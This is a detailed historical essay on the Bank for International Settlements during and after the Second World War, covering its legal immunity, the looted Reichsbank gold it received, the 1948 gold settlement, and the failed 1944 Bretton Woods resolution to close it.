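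The government soon reversed its position on the BIS's directors too. In October France asked Britain to have the BIS's chairman stop any transfer to the Reichsbank of other Czechoslovak gold, which was reportedly in Amsterdam and Bern. The chairman was Sir Otto Niemeyer, a director of the Bank of England. Norman decided that the Chancellor, rather than he and Niemeyer, should settle the question, and went to see Simon on 10 October. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, also attended the meeting, which the Bank's history calls long and controversial. That evening the Foreign Office telegraphed Paris that Britain was prepared in principle to direct Niemeyer and Norman to protest and to ask the BIS's president to refuse such a transfer, if the French directors joined them.

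France welcomed the proposal, on the grounds that "the state of war overrides political considerations". The proposal was close to the joint action that Norman had rejected in March. In June, Simon had told MPs that the BIS's directors did not get their authority from the British government. But the immunity had never protected the directors from their own governments, and the two governments had few other means of influence because the gold lay in neutral countries, where their banking controls did not apply.

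### The American freeze

The United States had made no comparable promise. Before the war, several BIS member countries had tried to secure freedom of movement for the bank's funds in war as well as in peace, but Washington had declined to guarantee this, according to the American government study *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*. The US central bank had never taken up its right to a seat on the BIS's board.

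American controls began with Executive Order 8389 of 10 April 1940, which froze Norwegian and Danish assets after Germany invaded those countries. The order was extended to Switzerland in June 1941 and eventually covered every European country except Britain. Owners could use frozen assets only with a licence from the US Treasury. The authorities also surveyed foreign property, and a Federal Reserve Bank of New York circular about the survey covered all property in the United States on 14 June 1941 in which any foreign country or its nationals had an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect".

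Neutral countries could get general licences, which permitted whole classes of transactions without a separate application for each. According to papers held by Dodis, an archive of Swiss diplomatic documents, General License 50 allowed the Swiss National Bank to act for itself, the Swiss government or Swiss nationals, but not for any other blocked country or its nationals. The BIS would have struggled under such terms because its customers included the central banks of many blocked countries.

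A note to the balance sheet for 31 March 1942, in the annual report of the BIS (1942), states that the bank needed a US Treasury licence to use its dollar assets and the gold it held in the United States. The note also states that the governments of other countries with exchange restrictions had declared the BIS immune from such measures "in time of peace or war".

In July 1942 the US Treasury refused to let the BIS move $1 million from its New York account to the Swiss National Bank. The Treasury suspected that the BIS was shifting assets to neutral countries to escape American controls, and that Germany and its allies controlled the bank. Dean Acheson, an Assistant Secretary of State, gave the more cautious reason that the Axis powers might yet seize the BIS and run it for their own purposes. The United States released the assets only after the BIS agreed in May 1948 to hand over looted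 gold it had received from Germany during the war.

### Did immunity fail, or did it survive in reduced form?

A critic could conclude from these events that immunity helped the aggressor in peace and then failed in war, and there is good evidence for the first half. In March 1939 the British government blocked Czechoslovak assets that banks in Britain held directly, but not the Czechoslovak gold that the Bank of England held for the BIS. Both had the same rightful owners and the same occupier wanted both. The main legal difference was the BIS's immunity. But that immunity only stopped governments from intervening. The BIS's management still chose to honour the order, and Norman chose not to object.

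The BIS's immunity failed only in part when war came. Governments restricted how the bank could move and use its gold and money, but they did not take these assets away. Its turnover in the year to March 1942 was less than half that of the year before, which it blamed on the spread of the war and of financial warfare, "not least in the United States". Its foreign exchange business shrank from 444 million Swiss gold francs in the last full year of peace to 4 million in 1943–44. Yet its balance sheet fell by only about 4 per cent in the year to March 1942, from 495.8 million to 476.6 million.

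Alternatively, immunity may have survived in a reduced form because both sides wanted the bank to continue to exist. Norman and his colleagues hoped it would help with post-war problems. They discouraged new business to keep it clearly neutral, a policy the BIS set out in rules of December 1939. The German and Italian central banks valued it as a place where the two sides could meet immediately after the war. In 1942 the Reichsbank and the British Treasury both accepted another term for the BIS's American president, Thomas McKittrick, despite objections from Nazi Party leaders.

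British ministers defended Britain's connection with the BIS throughout the war. They told Parliament in October 1940 that Britain had rights under the bank's 1930 trust agreement and that leaving would not be in the national interest (Hansard (1940)). In October 1942 the Chancellor estimated that enemy interests held about half the BIS's shares, but he refused to put the bank on the blacklist of firms that Britons could not trade with (Hansard (1942)). In June 1944, a month before an Allied conference voted to close the BIS, a Treasury official argued that cutting the connection would mean an "immediate loss to the war effort".

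This explanation fits Britain's conduct better than simple failure does, but it attributes the immunity that survived more to shared interest than to law. Britain honoured the immunity strictly when Czechoslovakia stood to lose by it, but overrode it as soon as Britain itself might lose. The immunity that remained roughly suited British policy. For example, the Treasury was willing to authorize orders for neutrals, and the BIS's main dealings with London during the war were transfers of gold from dangerous places to safer ones.

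The United States is a rough comparison for Britain because it had neither promised the BIS immunity nor taken a seat on its board. It refused even a transfer to the central bank of neutral Switzerland, and it kept the BIS's assets frozen for three years after the war in Europe ended. Britain's promise may therefore have led it to treat the BIS somewhat better, though its stake in the bank could also explain the difference. In both countries the BIS needed official permission to move its gold, the restriction its founders had tried to rule out.

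## How did a neutral bank come to hold looted gold?

Between February 1940 and April 1945, the Reichsbank delivered about 13.5 tonnes of new gold to the BIS. Allied investigators later traced about 3.7 tonnes of it to the central banks of the Netherlands, Belgium and Italy. The BIS had promised to stay neutral, but its rules for doing so covered which countries it served and where, not how a customer had acquired its gold. The BIS also had a strong reason not to ask, because Germany was using much of the gold to pay interest it owed the bank.

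### A bank without board meetings

Most of the BIS's directors headed central banks, and many of their countries were now at war with each other. The directors suspended board meetings until the war ended and voted by post on decisions that could not wait, such as approving the annual accounts (BIS).

Two attempts to arrange closer supervision failed. In October 1939 the governor of the Bank of France suggested occasional meetings of the neutral directors, who would hold proxies from the others. The British directors disliked the idea, and Niemeyer talked the French out of it. In January 1940 McKittrick, the BIS's new American president, proposed that the directors give written views each month on questions the board would normally have discussed, and that they visit Basel from time to time. The British and French directors rejected both of McKittrick's proposals, according to the Bank of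 England's history. Their caution probably spared them awkward contacts with the enemy, but it left the managers to run the bank with little oversight.

The bank's managers came from both sides of the war. McKittrick oversaw a French general manager, Roger Auboin, and a German assistant general manager, Paul Hechler, whose papers appear in the BIS's guide to its archive (1998). From May to October 1940 the bank worked from a hotel in the Swiss mountains, because Switzerland planned to evacuate its border areas if fighting broke out (BIS). Its German directors included Walther Funk and Emil Puhl, the president and vice-president of the Reichsbank. Tribunals at Nuremberg later convicted both men of war crimes (The Critic, *The American who let the Nazis rebuild Germany*).

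### The bargaining over McKittrick

In February 1941, while the United States was still neutral, Hechler told a US Treasury representative that the bank's officers unanimously wanted to keep McKittrick, its American president, as a link with America, according to *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*. That summer McKittrick wanted to go to Washington to clear up the bank's position, but he gave up the trip. The British directors had feared that in his absence people from Berlin and Vichy would appear to be running the bank, and that the Allies might then blacklist it.

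His position became harder when the United States entered the war in December 1941. His term was due to end a year later, and Nazi Party leaders, unlike the Reichsbank, opposed renewing it. Early in 1942 Axis members of the management suggested a compromise in which the president would share authority with two neutral directors, but it was not adopted.

In May 1942 McKittrick proposed his own plan. Ernst Weber, the president of the Swiss National Bank, would become chairman, a post vacant since May 1940, and McKittrick would be allowed to visit the United States. To meet British objections, Norman would appoint a deputy who lived in Switzerland. Norman refused to appoint one and worried that choosing a new chairman would cause political controversy. The British Treasury eventually accepted Weber on condition that McKittrick stayed, and promised to help McKittrick make his visit. Weber became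 chairman on 1 December and nominated McKittrick for another term (Bank of England).

McKittrick had made the journey a condition of serving again and was away from Basel from late October 1942 until 7 May 1943, according to Nishimuta's *第二次世界大戦期の国際決済銀行(5)* (1999), a Japanese article on the wartime BIS. While he was away, the Reichsbank began paying all its interest to the BIS in gold.

### The neutrality rules of December 1939

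On 18 December 1939 the BIS told its members and correspondents that it would carry out only operations "above reproach both from the point of view of belligerents and neutrals". It announced three rules (BIS):

1. It would not carry out a financial operation for a belligerent's central bank on the market, or in the currency, of a country with which that belligerent was at war.
2. It would not use its own assets in a belligerent country to make payments to that country's enemy, or hold gold or other assets there in its own name for the enemy's central bank.
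3. Before any transaction it would take suitable steps, including asking its correspondents for statements, to satisfy itself that the transaction did not break the first two rules.

These rules stopped the BIS from, for example, buying sterling for the Reichsbank or holding German gold in London under its own name. When the war began, the BIS held a small Reichsbank gold account there, about 60 kg, in this way, and it thinks the Bank of England would not have known whose gold it was. The BIS moved the account to Bern on 14 October 1939, six weeks after Britain declared war (BIS).

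The rules did not require the BIS to ask where gold came from. The third rule provided for inquiries only into breaches of the other two. If the Reichsbank deposited gold in neutral Switzerland and used it to pay Hungary, the rules allowed the transaction even if the gold was stolen, because it involved no enemy's market or currency. The managers could have read "above reproach" more broadly and refused doubtful gold. They had reason to be cautious, because the Reichsbank had used the BIS to obtain Czechoslovak gold nine months earlier.

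The rules also did not cover how to treat the central banks of occupied countries. The BIS withheld the dividends it owed the central banks of Norway, Greece, Yugoslavia and the Baltic states. But from 1941 to 1944 it used the Reichsbank to pay the dividend of the Dutch central bank, whose gold Germany had looted. The Reichsbank deducted the same amount from its interest payments to the BIS.

### Why the German gold was hard to refuse

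In the early 1930s the BIS invested heavily in Germany under the Young Plan for German reparations. On the eve of the Second World War it still held 294 million Swiss gold francs there, mainly in treasury bills and in short-term bonds of the German post office and railways. This was about 58 per cent of its total assets of 509 million and more than twice the 125 million that its shareholders had paid in. If the BIS had refused Germany's interest payments, it would have lost income and might have given Germany an excuse to stop paying altogether.

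The bank could not easily replace that income, because the war had destroyed most of its other business. Its usual dividend cost 7.5 million Swiss gold francs a year. The bank had to use up a special reserve to pay the dividend in full until 1942 and in part for two more years.

Until March 1940 the Reichsbank paid the interest in Swiss francs. It then paid in gold until June 1940, did so again in October 1941, and made every payment in gold from January 1943 to March 1945 (BIS). Each time, the Reichsbank sold gold to the BIS, which kept the purchase price as the interest due. A typical instalment in 1943 was 102 kg of gold, which settled 289,750 Reichsmarks of interest. The Reichsbank usually paid two instalments a month.

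Andrew Crockett, who headed the BIS in 1997, thought it strange that Germany kept making payments connected with First World War reparations during the Second World War, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mystery of Nazi Gold Lingers*. One likely reason is that the Reichsbank wanted to keep the BIS as a post-war meeting place.

The last payment came on 12 April 1945, less than four weeks before Germany surrendered. The Reichsbank placed 34 gold bars and 155,000 gold coins, weighing 1,526 kg in all, at the BIS's disposal in Konstanz, a German town on the Swiss border. This was an advance on interest due later that year, and the BIS still treated the Reichsbank as an ordinary debtor. The Swiss authorities refused to let the gold into the country, so it stayed in Konstanz, earmarked for the BIS.

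### The audited figures

In 1997 the BIS published an account of all its wartime gold dealings with the Reichsbank. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand had free access to the bank's records, checked the account against them, and found no missing transactions. It did not examine currency dealings or give an opinion on the background to the gold transactions. The figures below cover the Reichsbank's gold accounts at the BIS from 1 September 1939 to 8 May 1945.

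| Gold in | kg | Gold out | kg |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| New deposits by the Reichsbank | 13,542 | Interest paid to the BIS | 7,792 |
| Bought from the BIS | 5,480 | Railway and postal payments to other countries | 6,018 |
| Already held when war began | 1,862 | Withdrawn by the Reichsbank | 5,809 |
| Postal receipts and an exchange of bars | 588 | Sold to the BIS for Swiss francs | 1,350 |
| | | Exchange of bars | 503 |
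| **Total** | **21,472** | **Total** | **21,472** |

Some of the gold in the table went to Germany. In October 1939, before it announced its neutrality rules, the BIS sold the Reichsbank 2,007 kg, which went from Bern to Berlin on 6 November. The largest payments to another country, for the Yugoslav railways, totalled 4,656 kg and ended in March 1941, shortly before Germany invaded Yugoslavia.

The table cannot show which bars were used for which payments, because the Reichsbank kept most of its gold at the BIS in a *sight account*, which entitled it to a weight of gold but not to particular bars. The BIS could therefore use bars from the Reichsbank in dealings with other customers. When it traced the 13,542 kg after the war, it found that it still had 3,893 kg, including the Konstanz gold. About the same amount had gone to Romania's central bank, 3,138 kg to Yugoslavia's, 1,119 kg to Bulgaria's,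 799 kg to Portugal's and 699 kg to Switzerland's (BIS).

The Tripartite Commission for the Restitution of Monetary Gold, run by Britain, France and the United States, compared the deliveries with captured records of the Reichsbank and the Prussian Mint. It traced 2,094 kg to the Dutch central bank, 1,607 kg to the Belgian and 37 kg to the Italian. The total, 3,738 kg, was about 28 per cent of the new deposits. The mint had melted down a substantial part of this gold and stamped the new bars with pre-war dates.

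Other published totals are much higher. *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets* describes all 13,542 kg as looted, but that figure covers all new deposits, whatever their origin. The historian Neville Wylie writes in *Gold looting by Germany was ignored* that Germany sold gold worth more than 428 million Swiss francs to the BIS. At the price the two banks used in October 1939, that would be about 86 tonnes, over six times the Reichsbank's total deposits. The audited figures are more reliable here because they list every transaction.

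### Seventeen bars stamped 1935

One batch from 1944 shows how the system worked. On 1 June the Reichsbank had 17 gold bars, stamped 1935 and weighing 199.75 kg, in its account at the Swiss National Bank in Bern. It ordered their transfer to its sight account with the BIS. The BIS also kept this gold at the Swiss National Bank, so the bars only had to move from one account to another there.

The BIS then made three deductions from the Reichsbank's account that month. On 5 June it took 37 kg to settle a German postal debt to Hungary, and on 15 and 26 June it took 102 kg each time as interest. Together the deductions weighed more than the 17 bars, which did not move. Each deduction reduced the Reichsbank's claim on the BIS, and the interest payments made more of the gold in Bern the BIS's own property. By the end of the war the Reichsbank's balance was zero, and the 17 bars were among 198 from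 the Reichsbank that the BIS still had in Bern. It handed them to the Tripartite Commission on 24 June 1948.

The handover does not prove that these bars were looted, because the BIS settled by weight and gave up every Reichsbank bar it still had. The date stamps are suspicious, though. Between March and June 1943, the Reichsbank deposited 76 bars stamped 1942. From August 1943, every bar deposited in Bern with a recorded date was stamped with a year from 1934 to 1939. This change would fit a decision to disguise newly melted gold as pre-war stock, but genuine pre-war bars would have had the same dates.

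### The 1948 settlement

The BIS today says that it cooperated fully with the post-war investigation (BIS), but the American account describes more limited cooperation. In June 1945 US Treasury investigators in Germany found evidence that the BIS had received melted-down looted gold. General Lucius Clay, a senior American commander there, recommended demanding that experts inspect all the bank's gold and records. In October McKittrick told an American official that the BIS would not hand over its records but would check them against any details of looted bars that the Allies supplied. He then promised to cooperate but still did not agree to open the bank's internal records.

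In 1946 the BIS offered to pay France about $1.6 million for the Belgian gold. American officials were reluctant to let France accept, partly because a separate settlement would make the BIS look innocent while they were trying to close it.

The Americans could also bargain with the bank's frozen assets. In February 1948 Auboin told a US Treasury representative that the BIS had accepted the looted gold "involuntarily" and wanted to return it to encourage the Americans to release those assets. In April the Treasury asked for 3,705 kg of gold, access to the records of all gold transactions from January 1939 to September 1945, and another year for the Allies to make further claims. It also wanted the BIS to give up the Konstanz gold (*U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*).

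The agreement of 13 May 1948 was more favorable to the bank. The BIS promised 3,740 kg of gold, worth about $4.2 million. In return, Britain, France and the United States agreed to "waive all claims" against it over looted gold that Germany had transferred to it. They acted for all the governments in the 1946 Paris reparations agreement and those governments' central banks. The Allies also released the Konstanz gold, worth about $1.7 million, and the bank's American assets.

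The BIS handed over the 232 Reichsbank bars it still had, including the 34 from Konstanz, and added 954 kg from its gold in London to reach the agreed weight. It sold the Konstanz coins on the private market that September. The US State Department announced that the BIS had "inadvertently acquired" the looted gold, and no court ruled on whether the bank had done wrong.

### What the managers knew

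The BIS argues that the gold's origin emerged only after the war, from captured German records, and that the Germans had melted it down to conceal where it came from (BIS). A Federal Reserve Bank study of June 1947 partly supported the bank, concluding that no one had proved the charges of deliberate collaboration. The bank's defence is convincing for individual bars, because a manager in Basel could not have told from a bar stamped 1935 that it contained Dutch gold.

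But the managers had reason to ask questions. In February 1945 an American Treasury official asked McKittrick what had happened to the looted Belgian gold, and McKittrick replied that it was still in the Reichsbank's vaults. So he knew that his bank's largest debtor held stolen gold, but assumed that none of it had reached the BIS. Two months later the BIS accepted the Konstanz gold.

McKittrick also told the official that the bank had stayed neutral by dealing with senior Reichsbank officials whom he considered cool towards the Nazi regime (*U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*). The Swiss National Bank had likewise relied on Puhl's assurance that Germany's gold was legitimate. One of its spokesmen later said its wartime bankers must have been "extremely naive" (JTA, *Swiss National Bank Admits It Helped Nazi War Machine During WWII*).

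The best evidence of what bankers could have known comes from the Bergier Commission, a panel of historians that Switzerland set up in 1996. According to JTA's *Report on Swiss Nazi Gold Trade Fuels Demands for Compensation* (1998), the commission found that Swiss National Bank officials knew they were buying looted gold and carried on with "business as usual". This finding does not apply directly to the BIS's managers, but the gold the BIS received in Bern had first passed through the Reichsbank's account at the Swiss National Bank. That bank's president, Weber, also chaired the BIS from December 1942. He could therefore have learned what his officials knew, although the BIS's board was not meeting.

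The British directors did not press the matter either. According to Wylie, the Bank of England dismissed signs of misconduct as hearsay. In June 1944, the month of the two interest payments described above, the Bank wrote in a report that it would be "incredible" for the BIS to risk taking tainted gold. That month a senior Foreign Office official, Orme Sargent, wrote of his "distaste and suspicion" at the contacts between British and German bankers.

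American occupation officials in Germany made broader charges in December 1945. They concluded that Axis interests dominated the BIS, and that it had given the Reichsbank financial intelligence and helped it rescue assets threatened with blocking in neutral countries. They also accused it of paying dividends to occupied countries even though the Nazis were certain to confiscate them. The BIS's own account of the Dutch dividend lends some support to the last charge. The claim of Axis domination is harder to assess, because the directors, not the shareholders, controlled the bank, and the directors had stopped meeting.

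Historians still disagree about how much blame the BIS deserves. Wrenn (2022), in *The Bank for International Settlements*, considers several standard histories too defensive, including a long study by Gianni Toniolo based on the bank's archives. He argues that the BIS "aided and abetted" the Nazi regime, and asks whether Germany could have occupied so many countries without help from the BIS and the Swiss National Bank. Given the sums involved, it is unlikely that Germany depended on the BIS alone for this. The Reichsbank's new deposits at the BIS were worth about $15 million, whereas the Swiss National Bank bought $280 million in gold from Germany (JTA). A large share of the gold that reached the BIS was also interest, which cost Germany money. The evidence better supports the charge that the BIS failed to ask obvious questions than the charge that it knowingly bought stolen gold.

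### What the count leaves out

The 3,738 kg covers only gold that investigators traced to central banks, not gold that the Nazis took from individuals. In the summer of 1942 Puhl, the BIS director, met Oswald Pohl of the SS to arrange for gold, jewellery and foreign currency to go to the Reichsbank. The arrangement, which they kept strictly secret, also covered gold melted down from the teeth and crowns of concentration camp prisoners (*U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*).

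The Swiss National Bank received more than 260 pounds (about 120 kg) of gold that the SS had taken from camp victims (JTA). *Switzerland and Gold Transactions in the Second World War*, the Bergier Commission's interim report (James and Tanner 1998), notes that the bars had no marks to distinguish them from others. In late 1943 the bank's directors discussed gold confiscated from deported Jews, but the commission found no sign that they knew such gold was in the bars they were receiving.

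The BIS's figures cannot show whether any of its bars contained victims' gold. The BIS kept its detailed Reichsbank files, but the German records needed to trace the metal are incomplete. American officials microfilmed some of those records and returned the originals to Germany, where they disappeared in the 1950s. The surviving microfilm is of poor quality. The BIS has published the number and weight of the Konstanz coins but not their previous owners. The 1948 waiver covered claims by governments and central banks and did not mention individuals.

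The count starts in September 1939, so it excludes the Czechoslovak gold transferred that March, which weighed more than all the Reichsbank's new wartime deposits. It also excludes gold that came by another route, the 15.8 tonnes that the Bank of Italy delivered in December 1943 to repay the BIS's pre-war investments there (BIS). Some US Treasury officials believed that the BIS had taken this gold with German help and wanted to pursue it after the war.

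## Why did the 1944 decision to close the Bank fail?

The settlement of May 1948 dealt with the BIS's looted gold, but the bank was supposed to have closed by then. In July 1944 delegates of 44 Allied governments, meeting at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, had recommended closing it "at the earliest possible moment". They were there to plan the International Monetary Fund, which would lend to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which would finance reconstruction and development. An earlier version of the recommendation would have barred countries from the Fund unless they helped to close the BIS. The Americans dropped that condition to win British support, and no government carried out the recommendation.

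### How Norway's proposal became Resolution V

Norway made the original proposal before 10 July. It called for the early liquidation of the BIS and a commission to investigate the bank's wartime transactions, according to a newspaper report of 12 July (*Monetary Conference*, Papers Past). The proposal went to Commission III, which handled everything except the Fund and the World Bank. According to the New Zealand delegation's report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, this commission had no organized preparatory work, unlike the other two, and simply considered whatever delegations submitted after the conference opened.

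FRASER's *Diary, Book 756* (1944) gives the fullest account of what followed, with transcripts of meetings held by Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury Secretary and president of the conference. When a committee took up the proposal on 17 July, Norway dropped the investigation from the proposal and asked only for liquidation. France supported Norway, while Britain and the Netherlands objected. A small drafting group then suggested that governments take the necessary steps to liquidate the BIS once the Fund had a board.

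US Treasury officials disliked this wording. Harry Dexter White, Morgenthau's chief adviser on the Fund, thought it would suggest that nothing was wrong with the BIS by implying that it should carry on until the Fund took over its work. Opponents of the Fund in Congress could then ask why the United States did not simply give the BIS more powers.

On 19 July the committee adopted a much stronger text, which barred a country from joining the Fund until its central bank had taken the necessary steps to "foster" the BIS's liquidation. Ansel Luxford, a Treasury lawyer, said the Americans had tied the measure to the Fund because they expected a procedural objection that the conference had no authority to discuss the BIS on its own. White recalled a vote of about ten to two, with Britain and the Netherlands against.

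John Maynard Keynes, the economist who led the British delegation, came to dinner with Morgenthau that evening. Morgenthau told his staff afterwards that Keynes was "livid" and had threatened to leave the conference if the text went through that night. Two American delegates, Dean Acheson of the State Department and the Chicago banker Edward Brown, also complained that the committee had passed something different from what their delegation had agreed that morning. Morgenthau postponed the next vote.

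The following morning he told the American delegation that he would stop the conference until he got his way on the matter. Half an hour later he offered Keynes a plain recommendation that did not mention the Fund. George Bolton of the Bank of England wondered when the earliest possible moment would be. "Not very early!" said Keynes, and White replied that it was early enough for the Americans. Keynes accepted the text, which became Resolution V of the conference's Final Act, reproduced in the Looted Art Commission's *Bretton Woods*.

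The abandoned condition was the only version that would have penalized a government for doing nothing. But Keynes had warned in writing that it would keep Britain, which was to be the World Bank's second-largest subscriber, out of both new institutions indefinitely. Morgenthau could hardly risk the conference's main achievement to close the Bank in Basel.

### Who wanted the bank closed, and why

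The most public charge against the Bank was that it had collaborated with Germany. Norway based its request for an investigation on this charge, and Commission III's report, reproduced by CVCE (2003), lists the recommendation to close the Bank under enemy assets and looted property. Morgenthau told his delegation that twelve of the Bank's fourteen directors were Nazis or under Nazi control. He presumably included directors from occupied countries in the twelve, since the board also had British members. His staff had prepared a paragraph on the Czechoslovak gold for the meeting with Keynes, but White advised against basing the case on the gold.

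Rivalry with the new institutions mattered at least as much to the Treasury. White's objections to the Fund-linked text were almost entirely about how Congress would see the Fund. The British accepted part of this reasoning. Nigel Ronald of the Foreign Office said that the BIS would have no function once the Fund existed, but he used this to argue for waiting until then.

The evidence for a third motive, the Treasury's quarrel with central bankers, is weaker. In his *Closing address by Secretary of the Treasury Henry Morgenthau* (1944), Morgenthau welcomed limits on the control certain private bankers had exercised over international finance, but he was not speaking of central banks. He told his delegation that he had never given the BIS a second thought before Bretton Woods and had never discussed it with the Federal Reserve. This is hard to reconcile with his department's refusal to release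 the BIS's money in 1942, but it does not suggest a long personal campaign. Norway's delegation was itself led by a director of the Norwegian central bank, Wilhelm Keilhau (Looted Art Commission). Still, the Americans distrusted the central bankers they faced at the conference. Luxford, for example, suspected that Bolton was not telling Keynes what had happened in the committee.

Keynes's own position differed from his government's. He told Morgenthau that the BIS was at least as unpopular in England as in America, and White believed Keynes personally favoured dissolution. But a few days earlier Keynes had told White that the Foreign Office wanted the conference to take no action. His letter to Morgenthau on 19 July endorsed the general purpose and objected only to the condition on Fund membership.

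The Dutch position was less clear. Johan Willem Beyen, who chaired the delegation, had been president of the BIS when it transferred the Czechoslovak gold in 1939. He opposed liquidation on 17 July, but two days later he seemed more willing than the British to accept it. That evening he reportedly told journalists that he had never opposed it. Orvis Schmidt, a US Treasury official and the commission's secretary, called him "a very shifty fellow" (FRASER). Beyen nevertheless supplied the word "foster", after Luxford asked him how a former president of the BIS would draft the condition, leaving policy aside.

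The American government was divided too. Morgenthau complained that State Department officials at the conference were furious about the measure. He overcame their resistance by telephoning Secretary of State Cordell Hull, who approved the plain recommendation.

### Why a recommendation could not close the bank

The delegates at Bretton Woods had no power to commit their governments. During a related argument over looted property, Ronald pointed out that the American invitation had said delegates would not need full powers and that governments would later accept or reject whatever the conference proposed. The conference's secretariat likewise held that a delegate who signed the Final Act merely certified that he had attended and had seen the conference adopt the texts (FRASER).

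The BIS could be dissolved only through its general meeting and with the cooperation of the governments that had founded it. Switzerland could not repeal the charter without the other six signatories of the 1930 convention, and in July 1944 two of them, Germany and Japan, were at war with the governments represented at Bretton Woods. Keynes told Morgenthau that to dissolve the bank he would have to sit down with Walther Funk of the Reichsbank, but Luxford said this was untrue.

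They were probably talking about different things. Dissolving the bank might well have required German cooperation, but Luxford's text required only that each country's central bank take a first step, such as sending the BIS a notice in favour of liquidation. Beyen had argued that winding up the bank would take fifteen years, and that under a stricter condition no country could join the Fund until the winding-up was finished. The word "foster" was meant to solve this problem. Ronald told the Americans that the word did not free Britain from its treaty obligations, but he did not say which obligation he meant. The Foreign Office may have thought that working to dissolve the bank would breach Britain's promise to respect the bank's charter.

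The United States was the government keenest to close the bank, but it was not a party to the 1930 convention and was not represented on the BIS's board. It was therefore badly placed to overcome these obstacles itself and had to persuade others to act.

### Why Washington gave up

American officials explained their retreat in Staff Draft No. 202, a secret paper published as the National Advisory Council's *Bank for International Settlements*. The Council coordinated American policy on international finance, and its staff committee wrote the paper to recommend what to do about Resolution V.

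The paper is undated, but the committee most likely wrote it in the early months of 1948, because the BIS's general manager raised the return of looted gold that February. It mentions letters from John Snyder, who became Treasury Secretary in June 1946, and the BIS's work as a clearing agent for European payments, which began with an agreement of November 1947. It also describes the BIS as apparently willing to compensate the Allies for the gold, so the committee almost certainly wrote it before the settlement of 13 May 1948.

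The committee began with the failure of American diplomacy. Soon after Bretton Woods, the Treasury asked all the governments that had adopted the resolution to carry it out. Morgenthau and his two successors, Fred Vinson and Snyder, also pressed Britain to meet them and plan the liquidation. The results were "practically nil". After much urging, the British tentatively agreed that the Fund and the World Bank should take over part of the BIS, but never made the decision final.

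The committee believed that most, if not all, of the other countries that had supported the resolution also no longer wanted to carry it out. If the United States stopped pushing for closure, no other country would take over, and resistance was now likely to be greater than in 1944.

The original reasons for closing the BIS had also weakened. Neither the Fund nor the World Bank now saw it as a competitor, and both thought it might be useful to them. The committee called the collaboration charge "contentious" and not necessarily important for current policy. The offer of compensation made the charge easier to set aside, because the Allies could recover gold from the BIS without closing it.

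The new clearing work gave European governments a practical reason to keep the bank. After the war, their countries were short of gold and dollars, and much of their trade ran through agreements between pairs of countries. If France owed Italy $10 million, Italy owed Belgium $10 million, and Belgium owed France $10 million, a clearing agent that knew all three balances could cancel the debts without moving any money. Under the November 1947 agreement, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg gave this task to the BIS, which already had accounts and contacts with their central banks.

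The committee recommended that the American directors of the Fund and the World Bank tell their boards that the United States would no longer press for liquidation and would regard the matter as closed unless another member wanted to pursue it. The committee saw no need to revoke Resolution V formally. The Treasury intended to unblock the BIS's dollar funds under suitable conditions, and did so after the gold settlement (National Advisory Council).

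### Law, usefulness or a change in Washington?

Of the explanations for the BIS's survival, its legal protection is the easiest to overstate. Its immunity from confiscation was irrelevant because Resolution V did not propose to confiscate anything. The rules on dissolution were a greater obstacle, particularly while Germany and Japan were enemies, but their consent should have been easier to get once the Allies had occupied both countries. The staff committee did not mention the bank's charter or its immunity among its reasons for giving up.

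The law required several governments to act together to close the bank. Britain could therefore block the process without openly defending the BIS or rejecting the resolution, simply by continuing to postpone the meeting that the Americans wanted.

The change of American leadership explains less of the failure than one might expect. When Morgenthau left the Treasury in July 1945, the campaign lost the minister who had been ready to halt a conference over it. But his immediate successor, Vinson, had answered "Amen, brother!" at the decisive Bretton Woods meeting when Keynes remarked that nobody wanted to keep the BIS alive. Vinson and his own successor, Snyder, both kept up the pressure on London. American priorities changed more than the Treasury's formal position did, as European recovery became urgent and the Bank's wartime conduct came to seem less relevant.

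Wrenn gives a broader political explanation. He argues that long-standing cooperation between American, British and German financial interests created the BIS and later protected it, and he links the bank to the effort to contain Soviet communism. Britain's delays fit part of this argument, and anti-communism may have influenced American policy towards European recovery as a whole. But the staff committee's paper does not mention the Soviet Union, although it was secret and the committee had no need to hide such a motive in it. The paper describes the retreat as giving up a policy that had failed and no longer seemed worth the effort.

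The BIS's usefulness is the strongest explanation for the final decision, but it does not explain why the bank stayed open from 1944 to late 1947, when it had little business and no clearing role. It survived those years mainly because Britain was reluctant to close it and other governments did not act, which gave it time to find new work. In 1950 Western European governments also chose it as the agent for the European Payments Union, a larger clearing system that operated until the end of 1958.

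## What did Swiss neutrality give the organizations based there, and what did it cost them?

The BIS survived partly because it was in Switzerland, which no army invaded during the war. The League of Nations and the ILO had the same physical safety in Geneva. But a neutral government has to convince both sides that it is helping neither, and a belligerent may treat whatever an organization does on neutral soil as the host's own act. Suppose the director of the imaginary Vaccine Reserve publicly condemned State B for attacking State A. B could do little to the Reserve, but it could stop selling coal to the host. The host would then have a reason to silence the director, even though it had promised to leave the Reserve alone.

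Switzerland met this problem in 1936, after eight Italian journalists staged a demonstration at the League. The canton of Geneva expelled them and the federal government barred them from the country. Italy's envoy then pressed the Swiss government to withdraw both measures. Pierre Bonna, head of the foreign ministry's foreign affairs division, described the envoy's language as almost threatening in a letter published in *La Suisse et la construction du multilatéralisme* (Zala and Perrenoud, 2019). For three weeks the Swiss tried to persuade the League's Secretariat to return the journalists' press cards, but the Secretariat refused to link its decision to Switzerland's. The federal government lifted its ban in August and overruled the canton in September.

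### From economic sanctions to full neutrality

The law of neutrality in the Hague Conventions of 1907 deals mainly with military matters. A neutral state must stay out of the fighting and must not let a belligerent move troops across its territory. The law provides little guidance on whether a neutral may restrict ordinary trade with one side. Swiss governments have treated that as a question of policy and have changed their position several times.

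Article 16 of the League's Covenant made the question urgent by requiring members to cut trade and financial ties with a state that went to war in breach of the Covenant. On 13 February 1920 the League's Council accepted in London that Switzerland's permanent neutrality was compatible with the Covenant. Under this compromise, known as differential neutrality, Switzerland would join in economic sanctions but not military ones. A narrow majority of Swiss voters approved membership that May. The Swiss soon used their exemption, refusing passage to troops the League wanted to send to keep order around Vilna, a city that Poland and Lithuania both claimed.

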